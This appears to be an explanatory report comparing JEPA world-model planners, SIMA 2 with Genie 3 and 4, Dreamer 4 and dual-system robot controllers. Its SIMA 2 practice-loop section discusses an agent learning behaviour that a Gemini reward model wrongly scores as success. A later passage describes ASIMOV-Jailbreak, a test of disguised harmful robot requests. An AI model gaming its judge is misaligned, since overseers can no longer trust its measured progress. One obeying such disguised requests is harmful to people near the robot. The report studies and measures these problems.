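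### A smaller and faster planner

Every JEPA needs something to stop the encoder from giving the same numbers for every frame. V-JEPA 2 relied on a slowly updated copy of the encoder for this, and other designs on losses with many terms or on encoders trained beforehand. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, found a simpler way. Their training loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

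The first term is the prediction error. The second, SIGReg, projects the encoder's outputs $Z$ onto 1,024 random directions and adds a penalty if the values along any direction don't follow a bell curve. Identical outputs would form a single spike, so the encoder has to spread them out. The weight $\lambda$ is the only setting that needs much tuning.

The model has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics card in a few hours. It represents each frame with only 192 numbers, so it can plan up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a world model built on a large pretrained image encoder. A full plan takes under a second.

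All the planning tests took place in simulation, and each began with a goal image. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison, reports that LeWorldModel succeeded 94% of the time and DINO-WM 92% in Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, LeWorldModel succeeded 72% of the time and DINO-WM 86%. A policy that imitated recorded behaviour, with no world model or planning, succeeded 84% of the time on the cube task. Planning therefore isn't yet clearly better than imitation, even on tasks that suit it. Maes and colleagues add that their planner works only over short horizons.

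### Changing the colours

*stable-worldmodel*, a May 2026 preprint with LeCun as a co-author, also tested planning in slightly altered scenes. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) had argued that a reusable world model lets an agent plan in novel situations without retraining. In a harder version of Push-T, LeWorldModel succeeded 50.8% of the time when the scene was unaltered. Recolouring the background cut this to 6%, and changing the colour, size or shape of the block or of the agent that pushes it cut it to between 12% and 26%. DINO-WM's success rate changed less when the block or the agent changed colour, perhaps because its encoder had been trained on far more varied images, but it was only 20% in the unaltered scene.

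In these results, a new background colour was enough to ruin the model's plans, which is hard to reconcile with an earlier test of the same model. *LeWorldModel* measured the model's prediction error when something unexpected happened mid-scene. The error was large when an object jumped to a new place, but much smaller and not statistically significant when a colour changed. The paper interpreted this as evidence that the model is more sensitive to physics than to appearance.

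Maes and colleagues also found that prediction error was a poor guide to whether a plan would work. The errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, even in unfamiliar scenes. This matters for LeCun's guardrails, which act on predicted states. An engineer can't conclude that the planner is safe just because the world model's average error is low.

Part of the problem may be that the encoder omits physical information the planner needs. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes cases where this happens even though SIGReg prevents the encoder's outputs from becoming identical. Extra training on physical quantities improved both prediction and planning, but this fix requires someone to know in advance which quantities matter.

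### What LeCun and his colleagues proved

The other May preprint asks when an encoder of this kind captures the world correctly. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, studied LeJEPA, a training method that combines SIGReg with a term that pulls together the encoder's outputs for related observations, such as two nearby video frames. Let $z$ be the true state of the world, for instance the angles of a robot's joints, and $h(z)$ the encoder's output when it sees a picture of that state. LeJEPA aims to solve

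$$\min_h\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z') - h(z) \rVert^2 \quad \text{where} \quad h(z) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

where $z'$ is the state in the related observation and $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ is a bell curve of the same width in every direction.

They proved that if the true variables are independent, follow bell curves and drift randomly over time, every best solution has the form $h(z) = Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. The encoder then recovers the true state up to that rotation or reflection, which preserves distances. Other solutions do worse because distortion makes the outputs less predictable. For example, if each variable has a correlation of 0.9 between one observation and the next, an output that is a straight copy keeps that correlation, while a purely quadratic one has 0.9², or 0.81. An output that is half of each (by variance) has 0.855, so training favours the straight copy.

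They also proved that, within a broader class of worlds, the bell curve is the only distribution for which this guarantee holds. The proof checker Lean verified the arguments, taking some standard background results as given.

If the cost doesn't change under rotation, planning with the encoder's numbers produces exactly the same actions as planning with the true state, just as turning a map doesn't change the best route. Distance to a goal image meets this condition because the encoder rotates the goal along with everything else. But *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) rightly calls the condition strong. A limit such as "keep the force below five newtons" concerns one particular variable, and after an unknown rotation no single output represents force. Engineers would need labelled examples to find the combination of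 outputs that does. *DSReg* (2026) aims to recover the individual variables instead, and notes that a JEPA alone can achieve only a weaker recovery, which can leave the variables mixed together.

The assumptions also fail easily. Klindt and colleagues tested a simulated two-joint arm. When they drew the joint angles from bell curves, the encoder recovered them with an $R^2$ of up to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. With recordings of an arm pursuing goals, the overall $R^2$ never exceeded 0.5. Useful robot data tends to look like those recordings, since people usually record robots doing tasks. The theorem also covers only the encoder. The model must still learn separately how actions change the state, which a planner needs to know.

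### The small text model that beat large ones

On 29 October 2026, LeCun and Balestriero released a result that drew much wider attention. In *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, Cadot (2026) reported the claim that a small model forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size, and quoted an influencer who said LeCun had been right. That claim is broader than what the researchers measured.

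In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters on descriptions of 940 million web images. Training pulled together the encoder's outputs for different descriptions of the same image. The researchers then tested, on 1,024 captioned images, whether the encoder groups the captions the way DINOv2, a separate vision model, groups the images. For each captioned image, they found the ten nearest neighbours of the caption in the text encoder and of the image in DINOv2, and counted how many matched.

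The text JEPA scored 0.184, meaning about 1.8 of the ten neighbours matched. Two LLMs from 2024, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B, scored 0.154 and 0.151, and chance is about 0.01. A model of the same size as the JEPA, trained on the same texts to predict the next token, is the most informative comparison, and it scored 0.111. The JEPA reached about the same score with 42 times fewer training samples, so the training method made a difference.

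The comparison with large models has two caveats. First, an image captioner wrote two of the three descriptions of each image, so visual knowledge entered the training texts indirectly. In a smaller experiment, replacing those captions with paraphrases of the original web text cut the score from 0.107 to 0.060. Second, one of the four training runs, which used a different setting, scored only 0.121, although the average of all four was still higher than the score of any LLM tested.

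This model received no goal and did no planning. Balestriero and LeCun state that their analysis doesn't cover JEPAs that predict the effects of actions. An LLM could score badly on this test and still be good at working out what a user wants.

The paper may matter more for the forecast because, if the text and image spaces differ only by a rotation, a sentence could in principle replace the goal photograph without an LLM to translate it. On a separate test, after the researchers fitted the rotation on 30,000 matched pairs, the text JEPA picked the right caption out of 1,000 for just under half of the images. That accuracy is impressive for such a simple link, but too low for instructing a robot. Captions also describe scenes that already exist, whereas an instruction like "clear the table" requires the robot to work out what the scene should become.

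### How far a planner would have to go

AMI Labs wants robots to handle much larger tasks. Its co-founder Pascale Fung told a machine-learning conference in July 2026 that a robot should break "clean my room" into subtasks and then into small motor movements, according to 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, a Chinese translation of the talk. To support LeCun's forecast, a JEPA planner would have to do this and also handle the kinds of work people give to LLM agents.

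Clearing four plates, a jug and a glass at 18 actions each would take 108 actions, or about 29 minutes of computing at V-JEPA 2's speed. Faster models can shorten that, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of actions. If a robot had only ten possible movements per step, an 18-action task would have 10^18 possible sequences. If the task were divided into three stretches of six actions with known subgoals, the robot would need only three searches of a million sequences each. Planning at several levels is therefore the right approach, and the 70% result shows that it can work for one object. A planner that directs an agent would need to find good subgoals over hundreds or thousands of steps and revise them when something goes wrong.

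A planner that fails when the background changes colour is far from ready to work in an unfamiliar kitchen. The forecast also covers software, and to direct a browser agent, a JEPA planner would need a world model that can predict what happens after the agent submits a form or sends an email. These experiments involved arms, blocks and simple mazes, so they provide no evidence either way on whether a JEPA world model could do this.

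A photograph can show a clean table, but it can't express abstract instructions such as "use the cheapest refundable fare" or "ask me before you throw anything away". *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) notes that in every joint-embedding world model deployed so far, people have written the planning cost by hand after training. The paper's model, S-JEPA, gets its cost from training instead, so it doesn't need a hand-written distance formula. It still takes the goal as an input, so a person or another system has to interpret the user's request.

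A much stronger test would put the planner in a kitchen that wasn't in its training data and give it a sentence instead of a photograph, with no LLM to interpret the request. The planner would have to leave the vase where it is, choose its own subgoals, fetch someone if a plate was cracked, and stop when the table was clear.

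## SIMA 2 and Genie 3: a language model trained inside a world model

SIMA 2, a game-playing agent that Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, is controlled by a language model, so a user can give it a goal in a sentence. A JEPA planner needs a photograph of the finished scene before it can start. SIMA 2 has also practised inside Genie 3, a learned world model. Google DeepMind has therefore combined the two technologies that LeCun treats as rivals, and the language model still directs the agent.

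*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) opens by arguing that AI models can summarise law more easily than they can clear a dinner table, and that language models never learned to act or to understand the effects of their actions. LeCun makes a similar criticism and concludes that AI needs a different architecture. The SIMA Team instead kept Gemini, Google's family of language models, and trained it to act.

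### What Genie 3 generates

Genie 3 turns a text description into a scene that a person or an agent can move through in real time, at 24 frames per second. The model keeps no 3D map of the scene (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*). If a user walks back to a temple after a minute, the model has to use the frames it generated then to recover how the temple looked. It has to consult earlier frames like this several times a second.

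Errors tend to build up when a model generates a world frame by frame. Genie 3's scenes stay largely consistent for a few minutes, and its visual memory reaches back about one minute. If a robot in one of these scenes left the dinner table for two minutes, the plates might therefore be different when it returned.

Agents can also take only a narrow range of actions. Users can type in events, such as a change of weather or a new character, but an agent can't necessarily cause those events itself. When Parker-Holder and Fruchter tried a SIMA agent in these worlds, it pursued its goals by sending navigation commands. Genie 3 also has trouble simulating several independent agents in one scene, reproducing real places and rendering legible text.

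Genie 3 never receives the agent's goal. It simulates what follows from each action, as an ordinary game engine would.

### Teaching Gemini to use a keyboard and mouse

The first SIMA learned more than 600 skills, such as "climb the ladder", according to Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025). Its developers trained its language component from scratch, so it understood only the words in the gameplay notes it had learned from. It couldn't produce text, and people had to tell it what to do one step at a time.

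SIMA 2 is a fine-tuned version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and faster models. It receives an instruction, recent frames from the screen, and its own earlier reasoning and replies. It outputs text in a fixed format, and a simple program turns parts of that text into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements. Other parts are dialogue for the user or the agent's own reasoning. SIMA 2 sees the same picture as a human player and gets no hidden data from the game.

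This makes SIMA 2 a VLA that writes down some of its reasoning. For example, when a user told it to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", it wrote that the phrase meant the red house down the street on the right, and then walked there. It can also ask a question when an instruction is ambiguous.

The training had three main ingredients:

- **Human gameplay** made up most of the data. Some players recorded themselves and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with one person giving live instructions and the other carrying them out. The pairs are more useful for learning to follow instructions, because the words came before the actions and caused them.
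- **"Bridge" data** connected the play to language. The team chose a fairly small number of good recordings, and the larger Gemini Pro wrote reasoning and dialogue to fit what was on the screen. Some examples included moments after the task was over in which the player did nothing, so that the agent would learn to stand still when it had finished.
- **Reinforcement learning** came last. Each task combined a saved game state, an instruction and a function that checked the result, and the agent earned a reward for succeeding. Contractors suggested most of the tasks by looking around a game and proposing things to do from there.

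The SIMA Team mixed some of Gemini's original training data into the fine-tuning to preserve the model's general abilities, but this only partly worked. Compared with the original Flash-Lite, the agent scored 8% lower on a coding test, 15% lower on competition mathematics and almost 20% lower on difficult science questions. The team calls this a minor regression, but the drop in science matters for a model whose general knowledge is supposed to be its advantage.

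### How well it plays

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that SIMA 2 succeeded 65% of the time on tasks in games it had trained on, compared with 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people. The tasks started from saved states outside the training data. SIMA 2 came closest to people at interacting with things and managing objects, and did worse at gathering resources and fighting. Hunting a deer in the game Valheim, for instance, usually requires creeping up from downwind and striking fast, and a deer that escapes is difficult to chase.

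The timed results understate how far SIMA 2 is behind people playing without time limits. Some tasks had limits as short as three seconds, and the human players often ran out of time because of slow connections or a moment's inattention. They did better without the limits.

Some tests also measured whether the agent stopped after completing a task. In certain tasks, a success message had to stay on the screen for several seconds, or the agent could take only a limited number of actions after finishing. An agent that reached the right result by chance and kept pressing keys would fail. Deciding when to stop also includes refusing unsuitable requests, but that wasn't among the eight skills for which the team reported results.

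Without the action training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks and Gemini Pro on 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. LeCun is right that learning from text and images had not taught these models to act, but further training closed most of the gap without a planner or a written objective. These were 2025 models, and *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes a newer Gemini that operates a four-legged robot and builds its own simulation of a pedal bin to practise throwing away cans.

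### Two unfamiliar games

The SIMA Team kept two games out of the training. ASKA, another Viking game, first became available in June 2024, so Gemini had probably read little about it. Gemini had probably read a lot about Minecraft, because the internet is full of advice on how to play it.

SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in both games. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 managed only two kinds of task, digging up dirt and fighting spiders, while SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories. The team ran each category from 15 starting positions, and a category could count even if the agent failed from most of them, so 26 of 50 is not a 52% success rate.

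People who had never played these games also struggled, succeeding on their first attempts at about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team concludes that its agent is approaching the performance of a newcomer's first attempt, but warns against reading too much into the comparison. People usually failed because they ran out of time, while the agent usually failed because it explored badly. People also learned a game's rules within two or three tasks, so the researchers counted only first attempts.

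Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result because earlier attempts to train one system to play many games had not succeeded. *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* quotes him as saying that playing in real time from the picture alone is "hard mode". He was open-minded about using SIMA 2 in robotics, and said the real world is "both harder and easier than video games".

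### A second Gemini for longer tasks

Google DeepMind says SIMA 2 still struggles with long, complex tasks that need many steps of reasoning and "goal verification" (checking whether the goal has been met). It also has a short memory, because it has to respond quickly and can't process a long history before every movement. These weaknesses affect two of the four decisions: choosing subgoals over a long task and recognising success.

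The SIMA Team's remedy was to have Gemini Pro direct the agent. Gemini Pro periodically looks at the recent video and sends SIMA 2 an instruction in plain words. It also writes a summary to read the next time, which works as a longer memory. In one demonstration, the combined system received a diagram showing how to build a campfire. It collected the wood and stone, found the campfire in the build menu and placed it. In another, a user began by saying "do the opposite of what I tell you", and the system did so for several later instructions.

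These are demonstrations rather than success rates, so they don't show how much the arrangement extends what SIMA 2 can do. They do show that its developers added a stronger language model to help with long tasks, and left the world model out of the decisions.

### Practice without human players

Human recordings are expensive, and no one can collect them for every new game. The SIMA Team therefore built a loop in which the agent practises by itself:

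1. A Gemini model, the "task setter", looks at the current scene and proposes a task that the agent can probably do.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model, the "reward model", watches the video and scores the attempt.
4. The team trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts, and the improved agent starts again.

The reward model follows a rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it took unnecessary actions:

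$$r = R(g, \tau), \qquad 0 \le r \le 100, \qquad \text{success if } r \ge 50$$

where $g$ is the task in words and $\tau$ is the video of the attempt. The researchers adjusted the rubric until the scores agreed with human judgements on a small set of recordings. The task setter can also see which skills score badly and propose more practice on them.

In ASKA, the team first ran the loop on a fixed list of tasks, such as picking berries and putting out a campfire. The original SIMA 2 passed fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, the improved agent passed them all and scored higher on average than experienced human players.

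The same kind of Gemini score both trained the agent and measured its progress. This is a weakness because the agent may learn behavior that the reward model wrongly scores as success. Suppose the reward model passes one failed attempt in ten and never fails a good one. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time would produce 20 real successes and 8 false ones in every 100 attempts, so 29% of its apparent successes would be failures. At a true success rate of 80%, that share would be only 2%. Such errors would therefore do the most damage in unfamiliar worlds, where the agent fails more often and most needs practice.

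A separate test makes it unlikely that the whole gain came from fooling the judge. The team ran the full loop, with the task setter choosing what to practise, and then had a person guide the resulting agent through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. It had learned from its own practice alone to use the game's unusual crafting menu, which the original struggled with. Because a person chose the order of the steps, the test is stronger evidence of new skills than of improved long-term planning.

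The team then ran the loop in Genie 3. SIMA 2 practised in generated city scenes, for example by looking for a lollipop in a candy store, and the researchers tested it in natural landscapes it hadn't practised in. Scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more out of 100, and on most of the nature tasks. Gemini did the scoring here too, and most of the tasks involved finding and reaching something. The experiment shows that practice in one generated world can carry over to another, but it didn't test whether the agent could clear a table in either.

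### Which component makes each decision

The SIMA Team's experiments use language models in several roles, and the four decisions fall to different ones:

| Decision | SIMA 2 with a user | Gemini Pro above SIMA 2 | Practice loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the request means | SIMA 2 | Gemini Pro | SIMA 2, for a task that Gemini wrote |
| Which subgoals | SIMA 2, on short tasks | Gemini Pro | Task setter between tasks, SIMA 2 within them |
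| What counts as success | SIMA 2 | Gemini Pro | Reward model, using the researchers' rubric |
| When to stop or refuse | SIMA 2 or the user | Gemini Pro for the whole task, SIMA 2 for each step | SIMA 2, or the task setter when it changes the task |

Genie 3 is not in the table. The loop ran first in ASKA, a commercial game, with the same kinds of task setter, agent and reward model. Moving it to Genie 3 changed the scenery and physics but not which component made each decision. SIMA 2 also passes the check from the first section, because it can play without Genie 3 after training.

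A world model that makes no decisions can still shape an agent's habits. If glasses never broke in a generated kitchen, an agent practising there would have no reason to handle them gently. Even a good judge would miss this, because the glass would still be whole in the video.

### Genie 4 brings Gemini into the simulation

Google DeepMind released a successor to Genie 3 on 27 October 2026. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes it as a world model with sound, more advanced physics and "steering powered by Gemini models". Google DeepMind says agents such as SIMA could learn new skills in it.

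Genie 3 could already respond to typed events. In the new version, according to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, Gemini interprets the prompts and plans what happens as the world changes, so the language model now helps direct the simulation as well as the agent. However, Genie 4 supports only about a minute of continuous interaction, less than Genie 3 did and far less than the hour SIMA 2 took to build its shelter.

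In an early robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. Rao lists "closed-loop steering of video world models" among Argon's uses in robot control, which suggests that the language model adjusts its instructions in response to the generated video.

This experiment is a step toward using a world model to make decisions, since a robot could search for a plan in Genie 4, as LeCun's planner does in its own world model. But something would have to propose the plans and judge the videos, and Gemini is the obvious choice for both in Google's system. Google DeepMind presents the experiment more modestly, as a source of simulations for robotics.

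### Dreamer 4 learns from a reward

Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed the Dreamer systems, which learn inside a world model without any language model. Scientific American describes how an earlier version learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft by trial and error, without recordings of human play. It built a world model from its own experience and used it to predict the results of its actions. Getting a diamond requires a long chain of steps, from gathering wood to making an iron pickaxe, and the designers rewarded progress along that chain.

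Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap presented in September 2025, reversed the order. Its world model first learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. The policy then practised only inside the model's predictions until it was tested in the real game, where it reached a diamond in 0.7% of its attempts. The rate is low, but the task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and the agent had not been able to correct its mistakes in the real game during training.

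Dreamer 4's training loop resembles SIMA 2's, except for the source of the reward. In SIMA 2's loop, Gemini can turn a new sentence into a task and score the result. Dreamer 4 learned to predict rewards for tasks its designers had defined, such as mining a log or crafting a pickaxe. It has no component that could interpret a new request such as "build something my grandmother would like".

Dreamer 4's policy also reads from the network that predicts the game, so the world model is its backbone. At test time the policy acts directly, without searching through imagined futures. Although the agent has no language model, its designers, not the world model, chose the targets and defined what counted as reaching them. The policy works out how to reach each one.

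### Silver and Sutton on learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, expect rewards to play a much larger part in future agents. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they predict that agents will learn mostly from their own interactions with the world, and that the resulting data will eventually far exceed what people have written. They want "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment's response to an action, not from a person's judgment of it beforehand. For example, a health agent might learn from heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results.

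To choose among those signals, Silver and Sutton propose a trained network that turns them into a reward for each user's goal. They would adjust it whenever users are dissatisfied. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The network would define success and would need some understanding of what the user meant. Silver and Sutton don't require it to be a language model, but one could do the job, much as Gemini does in SIMA 2's loop.

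*SIMA 2* cites the essay approvingly, and the agent's training is a partial example of what Silver and Sutton want. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward came from checks on what happened in the game. In the practice loop, Gemini scored actions based on their results, but the score was still a model's judgment, based on what it had learned from human data.

The forecast is mainly about where agents get their training, so it could come true while language models remain in control. A model that started with text and then learned mostly from its own experience would still read requests and choose steps. Eventually "language model" might no longer be the right name for it, since most of its training would not involve predicting text. That would be a gradual change to the executive core, whereas LeCun predicts a switch to a separate planner.

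Sutton went further when speaking for himself in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that language models imitate people and predict what a person would say, while an intelligent agent has to predict what will happen. He also argued that predicting the next word isn't a real goal, because it doesn't aim to change anything in the world. Without a goal, in his view, a system can't tell which of its actions were right, so it can't learn from them as it goes along. He doubted that imitation was even a good starting point for an agent that learns from experience.

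The SIMA experiments partly support him. Gemini almost always failed without action training, and SIMA 2 improves only when its developers retrain it between rounds, while human players learned ASKA's rules in a few minutes. But his doubts about the starting point look weaker. After action training in English alone, SIMA 2 could follow instructions in French and German and work out what an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji meant. It got those abilities from Gemini's earlier training, and then improved in ASKA without more human recordings.

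Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that wants to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of human data. If the company does this without a pretrained language model, its work will be a better test of the forecast than SIMA 2. Its systems would also have to handle open-ended requests from users to be evidence against language models directing agents. A system that discovers superb strategies for a goal chosen by its designers would be closer to AlphaGo, whose only goal was to win at Go.

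### Hassabis expects the two to merge

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agrees with the critics that current language models lack important abilities. In interviews in early 2026, he named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency. Models are inconsistent in that the same one can solve very hard problems but fail at easy ones. SIMA 2 has similar limits in the first two areas, because it is retrained between rounds and struggles with long tasks.

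His remedy is to add a world model to Gemini, whereas LeCun expects world models to replace it. In a May 2025 post about Google's plans for a universal assistant, he wrote that the company was working to extend Gemini 2.5 Pro into a world model that could make plans and imagine new experiences. He has also said that he expects large pretrained models to be a key component of human-level AI, but that it is an open question whether they will be enough on their own.

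Hassabis has an obvious commercial interest in this forecast, as LeCun does in his. Hassabis's forecast also matches what Google DeepMind has built so far: Gemini is the core of SIMA 2, sets and scores its practice tasks, and now steers Genie 4. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Hassabis helps decide what the company builds. Better evidence would come from a fair comparison on the long tasks that are difficult for SIMA 2. Gemini would direct one agent and a world-model planner would direct another, with both given the same single sentence as their only instruction.

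## Robot developers who put a language model above an action model

When Google DeepMind put Gemini Pro above SIMA 2 in its video-game experiments, it copied an arrangement already common in robots. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) calls it a dual-system architecture, in which one model plans the task and a vision-language-action model (VLA) turns the plan into low-level commands. Google DeepMind, the humanoid maker Figure and the startup Physical Intelligence all use versions of it, which differ mainly in what the upper model sends to the lower one.

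### How a VLA turns a sentence into movement

Hong and Ren (2026), in *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation*, use a model called OpenVLA to explain how developers convert a language model into a robot policy. For each movement, OpenVLA goes through these steps:

1. Two image encoders divide the current camera frame into the same 256 patches. One describes each patch with 1,024 numbers and the other with 1,152.
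2. A small network converts those 2,176 numbers into 4,096, the size of list that the language model uses for a piece of text.
3. The software inserts the 256 converted patches into the instruction, and Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, processes the whole sequence.
4. Llama 2 outputs seven tokens, one after another, and a fixed procedure turns them into the seven numbers of an arm command.

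The probability of a command $s$, given the image $o$ and the instruction $c$, is

$$p(s \mid o, c) = \prod_{j=1}^{7} p(s_j \mid o, c, s_{<j})$$

where $s_{<j}$ stands for the tokens already produced. A chatbot calculates its next word in the same way. OpenVLA uses only the current frame, so it has no record of what it has done. If someone told it to wipe a clean table twice, it couldn't tell whether it had already wiped it once.

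Newer VLAs have some memory and plan a short burst of movement at a time. π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, has a separate "action expert" that starts from random numbers and refines them over five rounds into 50 consecutive commands. On most of the company's robots that is one second of movement, and the robot executes 15 or 25 of the commands before switching to a fresh set. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, give the training objective as roughly

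$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\right]$$

where $a$ stands for the recorded commands, $o$ for recent observations and $C$ for the prompt. The policy learns to reproduce what the robot did in the recordings when the prompt and the scene looked similar. No term measures whether the task succeeded, so any information about the goal has to come through $C$. In a simple VLA, $C$ is one sentence, such as "clean up the kitchen". An upper model can replace that sentence with a more specific one and change it as the work goes on.

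Developers also split the system for speed. A large model that reasons in words is too slow to correct a slipping grip. *Figure Helix*, an online summary, reports that in Figure's first Helix system the upper model ran seven to nine times a second and the lower one 200 times. The arm received 22 to 29 commands for each update from the upper model.

### Google DeepMind sends instructions in words

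Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 1.5, the VLA with a thinking mode described in the first section, together with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 ("ER" stands for embodied reasoning). According to Google DeepMind (2025), the ER model "orchestrates a robot's activities" by planning, estimating its own progress and success, searching the web when it needs information, and giving the VLA a plain-language instruction for each step. Byrne and Xia (2025) explain in *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* that it can call a VLA as a tool, much as an office agent calls a search engine. Because the two models communicate in ordinary language, a developer can replace one without replacing the other, and a person can read the instructions afterwards.

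The next version, ER 2, came out in July 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes it as planning tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. It tracks progress until the task is done and tries to correct steps that fail. The language model can also stop the robot if someone comes too close. A new benchmark tests three other decisions that the design leaves to the model: whether to refuse unsafe tool calls, whether a task is possible, and whether to ask for human help when it is unsure.

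Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports a measurement relevant to recognising success. ER 2 found key moments in a task, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy, and its timing was off by an average of 0.96 seconds. A one-second error could make a cup overflow, though it hardly matters when a robot puts a plate on a shelf.

The action model is less reliable than the language model above it. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the company's own results for the Apollo humanoid with five-fingered hands: 92% for unscrewing a light bulb, but 36% for screwing one in, 40% for a task with a ziplock bag and 32% for one with a dustpan. The instruction to screw in a bulb is no harder to write than the instruction to unscrew it, so the difference probably comes from control of the hands, which a better language model wouldn't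 fix.

Parada (2026) introduced an improved vision-language-action model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November 2026. Across more than 200 tasks, it raised success rates by 30% to 100% over earlier models and worked 20% to 30% faster, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). Google DeepMind promises "human-level dexterity" on its product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, but gives no test figures there. In July, Parada had said the company was still working towards that level of dexterity.

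The best-known result comes from car plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Google DeepMind, working with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik, had Apollo 2 humanoids pick loose metal brackets out of bins and place them in containers in the order the production line needed. The ER model tracked the workflow and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Together they succeeded 96% of the time. This was a proof of concept, and the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) notes that the company did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the speed of the line. If the 96% refers to single brackets, the robot would fill a container of ten without a mistake only about 66% of the time (0.96^10).

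The pilot is good evidence that the pair can do useful factory work, but weak evidence about goal-setting, because the production line had already determined which bracket came next and where it belonged. The ER model had to track its position in a known sequence, which is much easier than working out whether an instruction to "clear the table" includes the vase.

At the same time, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test of refusals with hundreds of prompts that disguise a harmful request to a robot as a normal one. 凤凰网 reports that ER 2 resisted 82% of these attacks and the newer Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5%. LeCun's warning that an unusual prompt can undo a language model's good behaviour applied to ER 2, but the newer language model removed most of the problem on this test without a planner or a written guardrail. Google DeepMind wrote the test itself, and real attackers will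 try prompts that aren't in it.

### Figure sends numbers

Figure announced Helix in February 2025. Curiosity, an online learning site, describes it as a slow vision-language planner combined with a fast policy for a humanoid's upper body. Helix 02 followed in 2026 and controls the whole body. A third-party set of notes on it, also titled *Introducing Helix 02*, describes three levels:

- **System 2** handles language, scene understanding, goals and the order of behaviours.
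- **System 1** turns System 2's output into target positions for every joint, 200 times a second.
- **System 0**, a small network with ten million parameters, keeps the robot balanced and sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second.

Figure's System 2 sends System 1 a list of numbers, called latents, whereas Google DeepMind's upper model writes a sentence. Latents could include details that a sentence would omit, such as the exact angle of a handle, but people can't simply read them to learn System 2's instructions. Figure would probably also have to retrain System 1 to put a different language model on top, because System 1 was trained to respond to System 2's latents.

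Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen, in a four-minute run without resets or human help. This is a demanding test of walking, balance and grip. But all three levels were running, so the demonstration doesn't show how much System 2 contributed. A robot that had practised the same sequence many times might need very little direction from System 2.

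Figure calls Helix 02 "a single neural system". That label could affect the count, because the test proposed in the first section puts a VLA acting alone in a separate column. But the label matters less than System 2's job, which is to handle goals and their order. If System 2 is still a vision-language model, as in the first Helix, then a language model directs this robot too.

### Physical Intelligence adds pictures

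Physical Intelligence has moved step by step towards richer instructions. π0.5, from April 2025, used short descriptions of the next subtask as well as the overall request, and it could clean up a kitchen or bedroom it had never been in. In November 2025 the company released a version that improved through reinforcement learning, and in March 2026 it added memory for tasks longer than ten minutes, according to the release list on its website. π0.7 then added generated pictures of each subgoal.

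When the robot runs with all of these parts, it works as follows:

1. A high-level policy, built on the same architecture as the VLA, takes in the request, the robot's observations and the earlier subtasks. It writes the next subtask, such as "open the fridge door". A person can also do this.
2. A world model takes in that sentence and the current camera images, and draws what the cameras should show once the subtask is complete.
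3. The VLA receives the sentence, the pictures and some labels, including the desired speed and quality, and outputs the movements.
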